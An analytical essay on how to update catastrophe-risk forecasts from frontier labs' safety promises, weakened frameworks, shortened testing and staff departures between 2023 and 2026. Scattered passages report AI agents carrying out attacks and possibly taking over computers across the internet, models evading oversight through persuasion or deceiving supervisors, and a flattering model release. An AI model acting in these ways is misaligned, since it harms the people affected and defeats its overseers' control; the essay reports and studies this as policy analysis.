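OpenAI also published a system card for GPT-4, a document describing the model's dangers and the tests that revealed them. OpenAI and Anthropic published similar documents for their main models of 2024. A company that cared only about sales would be unlikely to publish its product's faults. However, OpenAI disclosed less than before about how it made its models. It kept GPT-4's size and training data secret, citing competition as well as safety.

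In May 2023, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Pessimists who expected the industry to deny the danger, as tobacco companies had denied the dangers of smoking, were wrong about these three. But the Signatories had not promised any specific action, so nobody could check by the end of 2024 whether they had kept their word.

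At Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks defining which risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those limits. Meta signed, although Yudkowsky had singled out its research group for scorning safety. Zhipu, a Chinese company, also signed. Their signatures matter if, as Lifland argued, the danger depends on the most careless of the capable developers. Most of the sixteen had not published a framework by the end of the year, but they had until the Paris summit in February 2025.

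### Barnett's case against an inattentive humanity

In November 2023 Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at the forecasting group Epoch AI, argued that the good news went well beyond the labs. Many stories about AI catastrophe assume that society will fail to notice the danger or will do little about it, which Barnett called the assumption of an inattentive humanity. In one such story from 2022, by Marius Hobbhahn, someone uses AI to create a virus that kills about a thousand people, and the public forgets about it as quickly as an oil spill. Stefan Schubert had objected that people would be far more frightened by such an event, because they would not understand it the way they understand oil spills.

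Barnett thought 2023 had strengthened Schubert's point. Within a year President Biden had issued an executive order on AI safety, Britain had hosted a summit, Congress had held a hearing, and prominent scientists had warned of extinction. All this happened while AI was still fairly harmless and had hardly affected the economy. Barnett inferred that the response would grow as AI did, though he didn't claim that the policies of 2023 were sufficient.

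He also gave a 60–90% chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt rules with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. Unlike the pessimistic texts from before 2023, this forecast specifies an event, a date and a probability, although people could disagree about what counts as "sensible".

If Barnett was right, Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises should both become less likely, since they depend on how people respond to early failures. Lowering the fourth from Carlsmith's original 65% to 50% and the fifth from 40% to 30% would have reduced the overall estimate from 5.1% to about 3%. Few people who thought the news of 2023 was good reported such a specific change.

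#### The replies

Several readers objected that all of this had taken hard work by people worried about AI, and that without them the world might have looked very different. They concluded that trying to govern AI can succeed, and that the people doing it should carry on. Another reader looked for cases where those people had had little influence. China had regulated generative AI, and the European Union had drafted its AI Act before extinction risk was widely discussed. But parts of Biden's order did look like the campaigners' work. So some regulation would probably have come anyway, but perhaps not the parts aimed at catastrophe.

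Credit for the response does not matter to a catastrophe estimate as long as the effort continues, because campaigners are part of the world being forecast. But if the response depended on a small group of advocates, it could fade once their opponents organised. One reader warned that the trend might stop or reverse, and another gave a 40% chance that by late 2025 respected safety researchers from different camps would call Biden's order largely unhelpful or disappointing. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

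People who think alignment is very hard raised a different objection. One wrote that the recent moves were slightly encouraging, because governments might eventually agree to halt AI development entirely, but that few measures short of a halt would make them much less alarmed while scientists understood so little about how the systems work. This is consistent with the rule, since even complete proof that every lab was careful would lower the estimate of the pessimist in the earlier example, which was 94%, by only 4 points.

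Some readers said they had been wrong. One thought that much of the AI safety community, themselves included, had misjudged how much regulation would come and how quickly. Another was surprised that governments had got the general direction right. This reader had become somewhat more hopeful, but thought that writing a test able to catch a deceptive AI was much harder.

These admissions are more trustworthy than most recollections because they run against hindsight bias and were made within months of the events. They concerned governments, so they don't show that anyone had misjudged the labs. But they are some evidence that careful pessimists' expectations about institutions needed correction.

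### Promises that cost little

A promise is evidence of care only if a racing lab would have been less willing to make it. By that standard, much of what the labs said in 2023 and 2024 was weak evidence. Signing the extinction statement required no sacrifice, and may even have made the signatories' products sound more impressive. The frameworks mainly restricted models that nobody had built yet. Testing was stronger evidence because it delayed revenue from finished models. The six months of testing on GPT-4 may be the best single piece of evidence that OpenAI was more careful than a cynic would have guessed.

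Suppose that careful labs and racing labs are equally likely to make a certain promise, but careful labs keep it 80% of the time and racing labs only 20%. On hearing the promise, the cynic from the worked example should not change their forecast. What happens next is informative:

| | Probability that labs race | Catastrophe estimate |
|---|---|---|
| When the lab makes the promise | 80% | 22% |
| If the lab keeps it | 50% | 17.5% |
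| If the lab breaks it | 94% | 24% |

A forecaster can therefore consistently be unmoved by a lab's promise and still become more worried when the lab breaks it, provided they would have been reassured if the lab had kept it. The forecaster in the earlier example dropped to 17.5% on hearing the promises of 2023, as if the labs had already kept them, so some of their later disappointment came from their own mistake.

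The calculation also assumes that outsiders can tell whether a lab has kept a promise. A vague promise is weaker evidence, even to a generous reader, because keeping it and breaking it can look the same.

A promise that is easy to make can still reduce the danger, even if it reveals nothing about the company's motives, because employees and journalists can hold the company to it. Voluntary practices can also become mandatory. California and New York law now require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and system cards, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. People who dismissed both as public relations in 2023 may have underestimated their effect, even if they were right about the motive.

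#### When incentives point the other way

OpenAI and Anthropic were among the more careful labs of the period in practice, even though their incentives were among the worst because AI was their whole business. Google DeepMind's staff held shares in Alphabet, which made most of its money from other businesses, so they had less to lose personally from a delayed model. Anthropic had set up a trust that would eventually choose most of its board, but critics pointed out that those directors would face much the same pressures as any others.

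The incentives labs faced were already visible in 2022, so a cynic who was 80% sure that labs would race had presumably taken them into account. The good practices were new evidence, and dismissing them because of those same incentives counts the incentives twice.

The incentives are nonetheless a better guide to how long a practice will last. A catastrophe estimate depends most on what labs will do once their models are truly dangerous, and by then they will have far more to lose by being cautious than they did in 2023. According to GovAI, Anthropic's main justification for substantially rewriting its framework in February 2026 was that the risk depends on every frontier developer and that Anthropic would fall behind by slowing down. A forecaster could reasonably have taken the practices of 2023 as strong evidence about how labs would act in 2024, but much weaker evidence about 2030.

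### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

Pessimists had a larger surprise in June 2026. Anthropic called for a coordinated pause, but conceded that a company pausing alone would mostly give the lead to whoever continued, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. Critics thought even a coordinated pause was unrealistic. One critic, Noah Giansiracusa, saw "zero chance" of a slowdown and said "Elon Musk would never slow down", in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

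On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive argued that the industry must improve its models more slowly. Altman and Musk backed him the same day, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026). Hassabis also supported the direction, and employees of AI companies had asked for something similar in an open letter that July. Musk had not slowed anything down, but even his endorsement would have seemed unlikely three months earlier.

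In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for pacing frontier development. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had carried out the attacks that became public through Hugging Face. He feared that within 6–12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over computers across the internet. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones.

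His plan began with outside evaluators working inside each lab, with access like an employee's. Companies in democracies would then agree on common standards and limits, and their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI made the same commitment within days, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Altman accepted that safety measures have significant costs but said pacing would be "well worth" them. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed a coordinated slowdown.

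This is close to the response to early failures that Carlsmith hoped for in 2021 and Soares doubted would happen. So far the labs' conduct supports Carlsmith more than Soares, while the federal government's does the opposite. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that in the eleven weeks after the September essay, the labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House and the country passed no new laws.

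On 30 November the leaders again called for controls on AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI could improve itself. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become, and would require labs to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Hassabis endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep AI under human control.

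#### The charge of self-interest

A leading company might want rules that preserve its lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning and was about to sell shares to the public. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture". He thought large labs could afford to comply, but the many companies making small custom models could not.

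The objection is strongest against the proposed laws, which would also bind Anthropic's rivals, and weaker against what Anthropic did alone. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and moved more than 100 technical employees to alignment and related work. A company that cared only about its lead would have had less reason to do either.

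Even so, the delay may have done Anthropic little harm. Amodei called it substantial, because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Other news may explain the rise, but there is no sign that investors saw the delay as a serious loss. Gangwar's *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (2026) reported that Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new model to improve future ones. The law Amodei proposed would make every lab wait 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic has so far accepted less than a quarter of the wait it would accept if its competitors had to wait too.

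In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts its own interests, and sometimes does not. He also considers its standard of care woefully inadequate and argues that by racing to set an example, it draws its rivals into racing too. On this view, a forecaster can come to think better of Anthropic without being much reassured, because better conduct than expected may still not be good enough.

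The calls were also a response to alarming events, and those events should themselves change a forecast. Suppose the labs' leaders impress the cynic, who lowers their probability that labs will race from 80% to 60%. But the same events convince the cynic that AI is more dangerous, so their estimate of the risk of catastrophe rises from 25% to 35% if labs race and from 10% to 15% if they do not. The cynic's overall estimate then rises from 22% to 27%, even though the labs behaved better than expected.

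## Weakened safety frameworks and shorter testing

The safety frameworks that reassured people in 2023 soon changed. Anthropic made its first major revision after thirteen months, and OpenAI after sixteen. Both companies had said from the start that they would revise these documents, so a revision alone is not a sign of racing. The clauses the labs removed, the replacements and the reasons the labs gave matter more.

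### OpenAI's framework before and after

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set out four levels of risk (low, medium, high and critical) in four areas. OpenAI promised to release a model only if safeguards had brought the risk down to "medium" or below. It replaced this document with its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) on 15 April 2025.

| Change | Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 |
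|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | Persuasion | One of the four tracked areas | Left to other company policies |
| Dropped | Emergency drills | At least once a year | "Deprioritised" in favour of continuous attacks on its own safeguards |
| Loosened | When to test | Throughout training, including after every doubling of effective compute | Before release, and earlier only if forecasts justify it |
| Loosened | Outside checks | Independent auditors check the test results | Outsiders test some models, "when available and feasible" |
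| Loosened | Nuclear weapons, and AI that copies itself | Tracked, with thresholds | Topics for research, without thresholds |
| Added | Rivals | No clause | OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system |
| Added | Misaligned models used inside OpenAI | Evidence of alignment required only at "critical" | Safeguards required for large-scale use once a model has "High" hacking ability |
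| Clarified | Whether safeguards work | Repeat the danger tests on the protected model | Write a separate report on the safeguards |

(Effective compute is a measure that counts both computing power and improvements in training methods.)

OpenAI also changed its thresholds for critical capabilities, tightening the one for hacking and loosening the one for AI research. In 2023, a model's hacking ability was critical if it could find and exploit serious flaws in all software. By 2025, doing so in many well-defended systems was enough. A model that could do AI research by itself, for example by finding a way to halve the computing power needed for training, would have counted as critical in 2023. Under the new rule, it must be a superhuman researcher, or produce a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the usual time and keep that up for several months.

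OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explained that the company could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it needed automated tests that could keep pace. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to the research list because nobody can study them fully without classified information. It dropped persuasion because the framework now covered only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI also thought many of the remedies for persuasion had to come from society as a whole.

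Critics answered that no society could prepare for what OpenAI had called critical persuasion, a model's ability to talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests. They have a point, and such a model might also use persuasion to evade human oversight. But OpenAI kept deception and social engineering as research topics, and a careful lab worried mainly about mass death could also have dropped persuasion from its safety framework. A racing lab is therefore only slightly more likely than a careful one to make that choice.

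OpenAI's unannounced changes are more telling. The twelve entries in its change log cover persuasion, drills and rivals, but they do not mention the end of testing at every doubling of compute or the loss of independent audits. In 2023 OpenAI also promised to test versions of each model that it had trained for particular kinds of misuse. The 2025 text mentions such training only as an example of what to do when OpenAI plans to release a model for download, and the log describes the new testing rules as "more detail". Perhaps whoever wrote the log thought these points too small to list. Still, a company that had found audits impractical could have said so, and I would expect silent removals like these about twice as often from a racing lab as from one that was not racing.

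An independent analysis, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, finds little real commitment in the new version, partly because OpenAI did not specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work. It adds that hacking ability is the only tracked capability that triggers safeguards against misalignment, and that OpenAI had yet to work out its response to critical capabilities. For now, the framework requires OpenAI to halt development when a model reaches that level, until the company has specified adequate safeguards. This is a strong promise on paper, but OpenAI itself decides when a model has reached that level.

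### What a lab may do when a rival is careless

Fortune (2025) reported that the new clause on rivals also drew criticism. OpenAI argues that once another company has released a dangerous system without good safeguards, the world already faces the danger and OpenAI's caution can do less to reduce it. Before lowering its safeguards, OpenAI promises to confirm the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce it publicly, and remain more protective than the rival.

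OpenAI may not have to do much to remain more protective than a careless rival. Suppose its safeguards stop 95% of attempts to get help with a weapon and the rival's stop 50%. OpenAI could let its own figure fall to 60% and still be the more protective company. The condition about overall risk would prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

Anthropic had adopted a similar clause six months earlier, with fewer conditions, in a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024). In its first policy, Anthropic (2023) had rejected the reasoning behind such a clause. It said it would not treat its own models as less dangerous just because competitors had dangerous ones too, since it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom".

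| | Anthropic, September 2023 | Anthropic, October 2024 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, is about to cause a global catastrophe | A rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | A rival develops or releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Conditions | Consult governments and, as far as possible, make the case in public | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate | Confirm the facts, announce the change, add no meaningful risk, stay above the rival |

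Anthropic left the footnote out of its list of the most notable changes. It kept part of the old principle by continuing to compare its models with the resources available online in 2023. A competitor's model therefore couldn't make Anthropic's models look safer, but it could reduce the safeguards they needed.

Google DeepMind made a similar change in February 2025, in the first revision of its Frontier Safety Framework. The company wrote that some safeguards do society little good unless every leading developer adopts them, and that its own adoption might depend on what the others did. The revision also included stricter measures, such as recommended levels of security against theft and a first approach to handling models that deceive their supervisors. In September 2025, the company added harmful manipulation to the list of dangers it tests for, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion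 from its own.

OpenAI had no such clause in 2023, and Anthropic's exception was for an emergency close to war, although defenders of these clauses sometimes say that they were there from the start. Still, anyone who had read Anthropic's October 2024 footnote had little reason to be surprised by OpenAI's clause in April 2025.

A careful lab might well want an exception of this kind, since holding back while a reckless rival goes ahead may protect nobody. A racing lab is only somewhat more likely to write one. Anthropic's change of mind is better evidence than OpenAI's clause, because Anthropic had named the danger in 2023 and then accepted some of it. A lab that used its exception would give forecasters much stronger evidence.

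### Anthropic and the promise to pause

Anthropic's other changes in 2024 look more like revisions made after trying to follow the first version of its safety framework. It extended the time between full rounds of tests from three months to six because the shorter interval had forced its teams to test often instead of thoroughly. In 2023 it had promised to set its warning thresholds well below the point where a model became dangerous, leaving a margin of a sixfold increase in effective compute. It dropped that figure because the science of testing was too immature to support a specific margin.

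It also added some demanding rules. Staff now had to make the case that a model was safely below each threshold. Previously, a model only had to pass a fixed set of tests. Anthropic also set a new threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, promised that outsiders would review roughly once a year whether it had followed its procedures, and promised not to use contracts to stop employees from raising safety concerns. A careful lab would be about as likely as one racing its competitors to make these revisions as a whole, and the explanation that early promises were unworkable holds up well here.

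It is less convincing for May 2025. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that took effect on 14 May narrowed the security standard for dangerous models, so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. A company in a hurry is perhaps twice as likely as a careful one to change a rule just before it first applies, though a careful company can also discover late that a requirement was badly drafted.

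On the same day, though, Anthropic kept the central promise of its policy. It could not rule out that Opus 4 would seriously help people trying to make biological weapons, so it applied the stricter safeguards. OpenAI did much the same that July for an agent in ChatGPT. Both decisions should have somewhat surprised anyone who had dismissed the frameworks as pure public relations.

The largest retreat came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped the promise to pause from its policy, according to PC Gamer. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026) opens with recommendations for the whole industry, then provides for a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside reviews, with a separate appendix on competitors. Anthropic (2026) said it had learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings and wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. GovAI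 reported that Anthropic also argued that a company slowing down alone would fall behind.

Unlike the three-month interval, the promise to pause is hard to call unworkable, because Anthropic had foreseen how demanding it would be. In 2023 the company predicted that its rules would become "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two, and it undertook to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. By 2026 it had changed its view of whether pausing was worthwhile while others carried on. The reasons the company gave amount to racing, so a racing lab would be several times more likely to drop the promise than a lab that was not racing.

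Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, agrees that Anthropic had basically given up on hard commitments but credits it for saying so. He thinks breaking a promise officially shows more integrity than breaking it silently later or quietly changing the policy just before a release. Other, less forgiving critics said the original promise had never depended on what competitors did, and that Anthropic's staff had not described it as conditional at the time.

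### Days instead of months

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that some testers had less than a week to test o3, which OpenAI was about to release, whereas GPT-4 had six months of testing. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers discovered some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months. Testers with a week would have missed them unless better tools had made the search much faster.

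OpenAI attributed this to automation. Under its new framework, published four days after the story, every new frontier model goes through automated tests. A committee of OpenAI's leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, then decides whether to order a "deep dive", which can include attacks by human experts or laboratory studies. If the automated scores stay below the warning level, the committee can approve the model without a deep dive.

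The reply is partly true. Part of the cut in testing time also has an innocent explanation, because GPT-4 was a new and much larger model, while o3 came from further training of a kind OpenAI had already used. Nobody would expect a careful lab that releases several models a year to spend six months testing each one.

Automated tests are weak evidence of safety because they measure what OpenAI itself calls "proxies" for dangerous abilities. OpenAI says it uses deep dives to check that the proxies are right, but a few days is only enough time to run the automated tests. Two weeks after the story, OpenAI relied on its standard tests when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o, a failure of the kind the critics had predicted.

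Allowing for all this, such short testing windows are still about two or three times as likely at a lab that is racing as at one that isn't. Two seems right for readers persuaded by the automation argument, and three for those who give more weight to the testers, who were alarmed even though they knew the new tools.

### Late and missing documents

Labs had also promised to publish the results of their tests, and in 2025 several fell behind. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April without a safety report. Particle.news' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework to Allow Adjustments Based on Competitor Actions* lists this omission among the reasons for criticism that week. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and did not need a report. In its 15 April framework, the company promised to publish results for "major deployments", and it decides which deployments are major.

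Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, available to the public in late March 2025 and published the accompanying document about three weeks later. Google had called the first release experimental, but the label made little difference to the risk, since anyone could use the model during those weeks. The worst case was Elon Musk's company xAI, which released Grok 4 in July and didn't document its safety tests until late August.

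Some of these lapses are much stronger evidence than others. GPT-4.1 was a modest improvement, and its missing report is barely more likely from a racing lab than from one that isn't racing. Google's delay is perhaps twice as likely from a racing lab, because the company apparently had the test results but launched before writing them up. xAI released its best model with no account of its dangers for six weeks, which is several times more likely from a racing lab. But few people had expected much care from xAI, so the news should have changed their views less than the same lapse at Anthropic would have.

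A missing document is also less serious than a missing test. It makes it harder for outsiders to check the work, and it removes a deadline that might have prompted the lab to do the work, but it does not by itself make a model more dangerous.

### The computing power that never came

OpenAI's promise of computing power to its Superalignment team was the most measurable promise of 2023, yet outsiders still cannot say exactly how far short it fell. Fortune's sources said that the team received less than promised, that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for chips, and that the company never made clear how to calculate the promised 20%. When Leike left, he said publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power.

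The team wanted the computing power for immediate use, and OpenAI made later delivery less likely by closing the team in May 2024. OpenAI could say that it still had three years to deliver the computing power. It might have planned to use most of it near the end, when there would be more capable models to study.

Keeping the promise would have taken a shrinking share of OpenAI's resources, because the promised amount was fixed and the company's total was growing quickly. OpenAI therefore lacks the usual excuse for a broken promise, that circumstances made it harder to keep. Managers also controlled those resources directly, so they needed no new science or cooperation from competitors. For these reasons, the broken promise is probably the strongest single piece of evidence against OpenAI from the period and several times more likely from a racing lab than from a careful one. The main reason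 for caution is that the details come from anonymous sources, most of whom presumably sympathised with the team.

### A scorecard that went up

Lists of lapses can mislead because people who collect them rarely collect the good decisions too. A regular scorecard avoids some of that problem. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from AI, has had panels of outside experts grade the labs in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance, for its AI Safety Index. The experts use public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire.

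| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |
| xAI | D− | D | D |
| Meta | F | D | D |

All of these grades were higher at the end of 2025 than a year earlier. OpenAI's and Meta's rose the most, although OpenAI loosened its framework and cut its testing time that year. A forecaster who had expected a general collapse of safety practice would have predicted lower grades.

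The institute changed its indicators and some of its experts between editions, so a difference of half a grade may mean nothing. The method also rewards disclosure: OpenAI gained credit in July 2025 for publishing its whistleblower policy, which is a real improvement but is unrelated to how long anyone tests a model. The institute campaigns for much stricter control of AI, so its low grades partly reflect a demanding standard, though that bias would not explain a rise in grades.

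The average also hides the scores that matter most for estimating catastrophic risk. In both 2025 editions, no company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI that surpasses humans. The labs were getting better at the ordinary work of a responsible company but making little visible progress on the problem Superalignment had set out to solve.

### Sooner or worse than expected

No text from before 2023 gave a date and a probability for this kind of conduct, so there is no exact expectation to compare it with. The forecast mentioned earlier, of only about a 21% chance that labs would weaken their commitments within two years, is a rough substitute. Anthropic's refusal to let competitors' behaviour lower its standards lasted thirteen months. OpenAI's promise of independent audits lasted sixteen months, and the team with a four-year mission lasted ten. The timing was therefore new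 evidence even for a fairly cynical person.

The labs also loosened their rules before the rules had constrained them much. Most people who expected the frameworks to fail had imagined this happening in a crisis, when a lab had finished a dangerous model and a competitor was about to release its own. In April 2025, OpenAI said that even without safeguards its models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology. The clauses on rivals all became more permissive, and a lab that already wants more freedom will probably want still more once it faces temptation. One could still take the timing as a good sign, because a company can think through its revisions in calm conditions.

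Two events were more extreme than a cynic in 2022 might have predicted. The cynic might have guessed that testing would shrink from months to weeks, but for some testers it shrank to days. The cynic might also have expected OpenAI to deliver only half of the promised computing power, and to deliver it late. The clauses on rivals, the delayed documents and the loss of drills were well within what a cynic would have predicted.

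It would be a mistake to count these events as fully separate pieces of evidence, because they partly share a cause. OpenAI had begun to release models more often. The reports of shorter testing, the release of GPT-4.1 and the new framework all came within five days in April 2025, and The Decoder linked the framework to the testing reports.

The optimist from the worked example gave racing a 40% chance. This optimist might treat the testing story as three times as likely from a racing lab as from one that isn't racing, and the framework and the missing report as twice as likely each. Multiplying the three ratios raises the probability of racing to 89% and the catastrophe estimate from 16% to 23%. But if the testing story already explains most of the other two, their ratios might be only 1.2 and 1.1. The probability of racing then rises to 73% and the catastrophe estimate to 21%, and nearly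 all of that rise comes from the testing story. The undelivered computing power deserves more weight as separate evidence because it came from an earlier decision about a different matter.

### Low risk from limited models

In August 2026 Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), the kind of report it had promised in its new policy in place of hard limits. In it, the company argues that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe undetected misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm if such misalignment did exist. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

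Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July. They thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

The low-risk verdict is therefore almost no evidence that Anthropic had been careful, since a careless company with equally limited models would have received the same one. It also does not show that the company had been reckless, because a lab can reasonably match its precautions to what its models can do. An estimate of catastrophic risk depends on whether the precautions will be good enough once the models are more capable, and METR's reviewers were discouraging about that.

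How the review was produced is more informative about conduct. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut any part of it, but cut nothing. Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments and kept all their conclusions. A lab racing its competitors would have been less willing to allow such a critical review to be published. But the reviewers had also seen an internal version of the risk report, and examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

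Anthropic also disclosed some embarrassing facts. Those that Mowshowitz highlights in *Anthropic Risk Report* include training directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run and a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Because the disclosure is a sign of care, a reader who learns of it and the lapses together may not change their view of Anthropic's motives much, but the lapses may make them more worried about its competence.

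METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had reached a harsher conclusion about an earlier report, from February 2026, finding that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk from AI that automates research. By November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic used as an early warning. Anthropic had updated its threshold for automated research since its previous risk report, so the lab had again both set the threshold and judged whether its models had crossed it.

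For its November work, METR had much more access to Anthropic's private data. This was a clear improvement on 2023, when labs mostly let outsiders test finished or nearly finished models. The public gained less, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. Without them, readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

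## Departures, and why insiders and outsiders drew different conclusions

Employees see things inside a lab that outsiders have to take on trust, so when safety researchers resign, outsiders try to work out what those researchers saw. By August 2024, only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI were left, according to Kokotajlo's count in Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). Kokotajlo did not think those who left had acted together, and described them as "individually giving up".

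### Seven departures, several reasons

The best-known people who left gave different reasons. Some distrusted OpenAI's leaders, some objected to its safety policies, and some mainly wanted to work elsewhere.

| Person | Left | Stated reason | Main kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| William Saunders | February 2024 | Objected to releasing products first and fixing them afterwards | Safety policy |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | April 2024 | Lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it neared AGI | Leadership |
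| Jan Leike | May 2024 | Thought too little effort went into safety, security and preparation for future models | Safety policy |
| Miles Brundage | October 2024 | Wanted to publish more freely and work independently | Work elsewhere |
| Richard Ngo | November 2024 | Found the leadership untrustworthy | Leadership |
| Rosie Campbell | November 2024 | Thought she could do more for safety from outside after her team closed | Work elsewhere |
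| Steven Adler | November 2024 | Was frightened by the pace of AI and the pressure on every lab to speed up | The race as a whole |

Unlike the others, Adler gave a reason for leaving that had more to do with the industry than with OpenAI. In a post that Fortune (2025) reported, he called himself "pretty terrified" by the pace of development and said that even a lab that wanted to be responsible could face rivals who cut corners to catch up.

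Ngo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, wrote that untrustworthy leadership was a significant factor in his leaving, but bad safety policies were not. He was commenting on Shlegeris's *Ten people on the inside* (2025), a post about what a handful of worried employees could achieve at a careless lab. He wished OpenAI had better security, but if that had been his reason for leaving, he would first have checked what measures it had and objected internally. He also thought it was very hard to know which policies a lab should adopt. In his view, many of the policies that he and other safety advocates had pushed for were mostly for show, and were useful mainly because adopting them required some sacrifice from the lab.

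Ngo's resignation is therefore weak evidence about OpenAI's tests and thresholds, but fairly good evidence about the people who would decide whether to follow them. Evidence about those people matters more to a long-range estimate of catastrophic risk, because doubts about a company's leaders apply to every promise they make, while the company can correct a bad policy in a month.

Outsiders disagreed about how many people had left in protest. One commenter on the same post thought one or two had, and another counted about six who criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left. Shlegeris, who had spoken to many people who left labs they thought incautious, said that most had not publicly criticised their employer, and that they had found the work very unpleasant and thought their research would go better elsewhere. Another commenter pointed out that "safety" is a more flattering reason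 to give for leaving than poor performance.

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the two heads of Superalignment, made contrasting statements about safety at OpenAI within days of each other. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", while Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI, according to Goldman and Kahn (2024) in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. Sutskever had voted to remove Altman six months earlier, so readers had some reason to doubt that his statement gave his whole opinion.

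### The same event, seen from inside and outside

Suppose an insider and an outsider both start like the optimist in the earlier example, with a 40% chance that the lab is racing and a 16% chance of catastrophe. The lab's managers then refuse the safety team's request for chips, which a racing lab would do 60% of the time and a careful lab 10% of the time. The insider sees the refusal and raises the chance of racing to 80% and the chance of catastrophe to 22%, while the outsider doesn't see it and stays at 40% and 16%.

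Months later a member of the team resigns without giving a reason. Suppose there is a 50% chance of such a resignation after a refusal and a 20% chance otherwise, since people also leave for ordinary reasons. The insider already knows about the refusal, so the resignation adds nothing. The outsider has to consider both explanations:

- Racing lab: 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 20% = 38%
- Careful lab: 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 20% = 23%

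The resignation is about 1.7 times as likely from a racing lab as from one that isn't racing, so it raises the outsider's estimate of catastrophe from 16% to about 18%. If the person leaving explains what happened and the outsider believes it, the estimate should rise to 22% instead. The last row adds an outsider who, like the cynic, starts with an 80% estimate that the lab is racing.

| | At the start | After the refusal | After a silent resignation | If the person explains |
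|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | 16% | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| Optimistic outsider | 16% | 16% | 18% | 22% |
| Cynical outsider | 22% | 22% | 23% | 24% |

On the day of the resignation, the insider can truthfully say that their estimate already accounted for it, while the optimistic outsider can truthfully call it new evidence. Yet the insider's estimate has moved 6 points over the year, more than the optimistic outsider's. The cynical outsider ends up close to the insider after learning almost nothing. Their final estimates alone don't show how much each person's view changed, or when.

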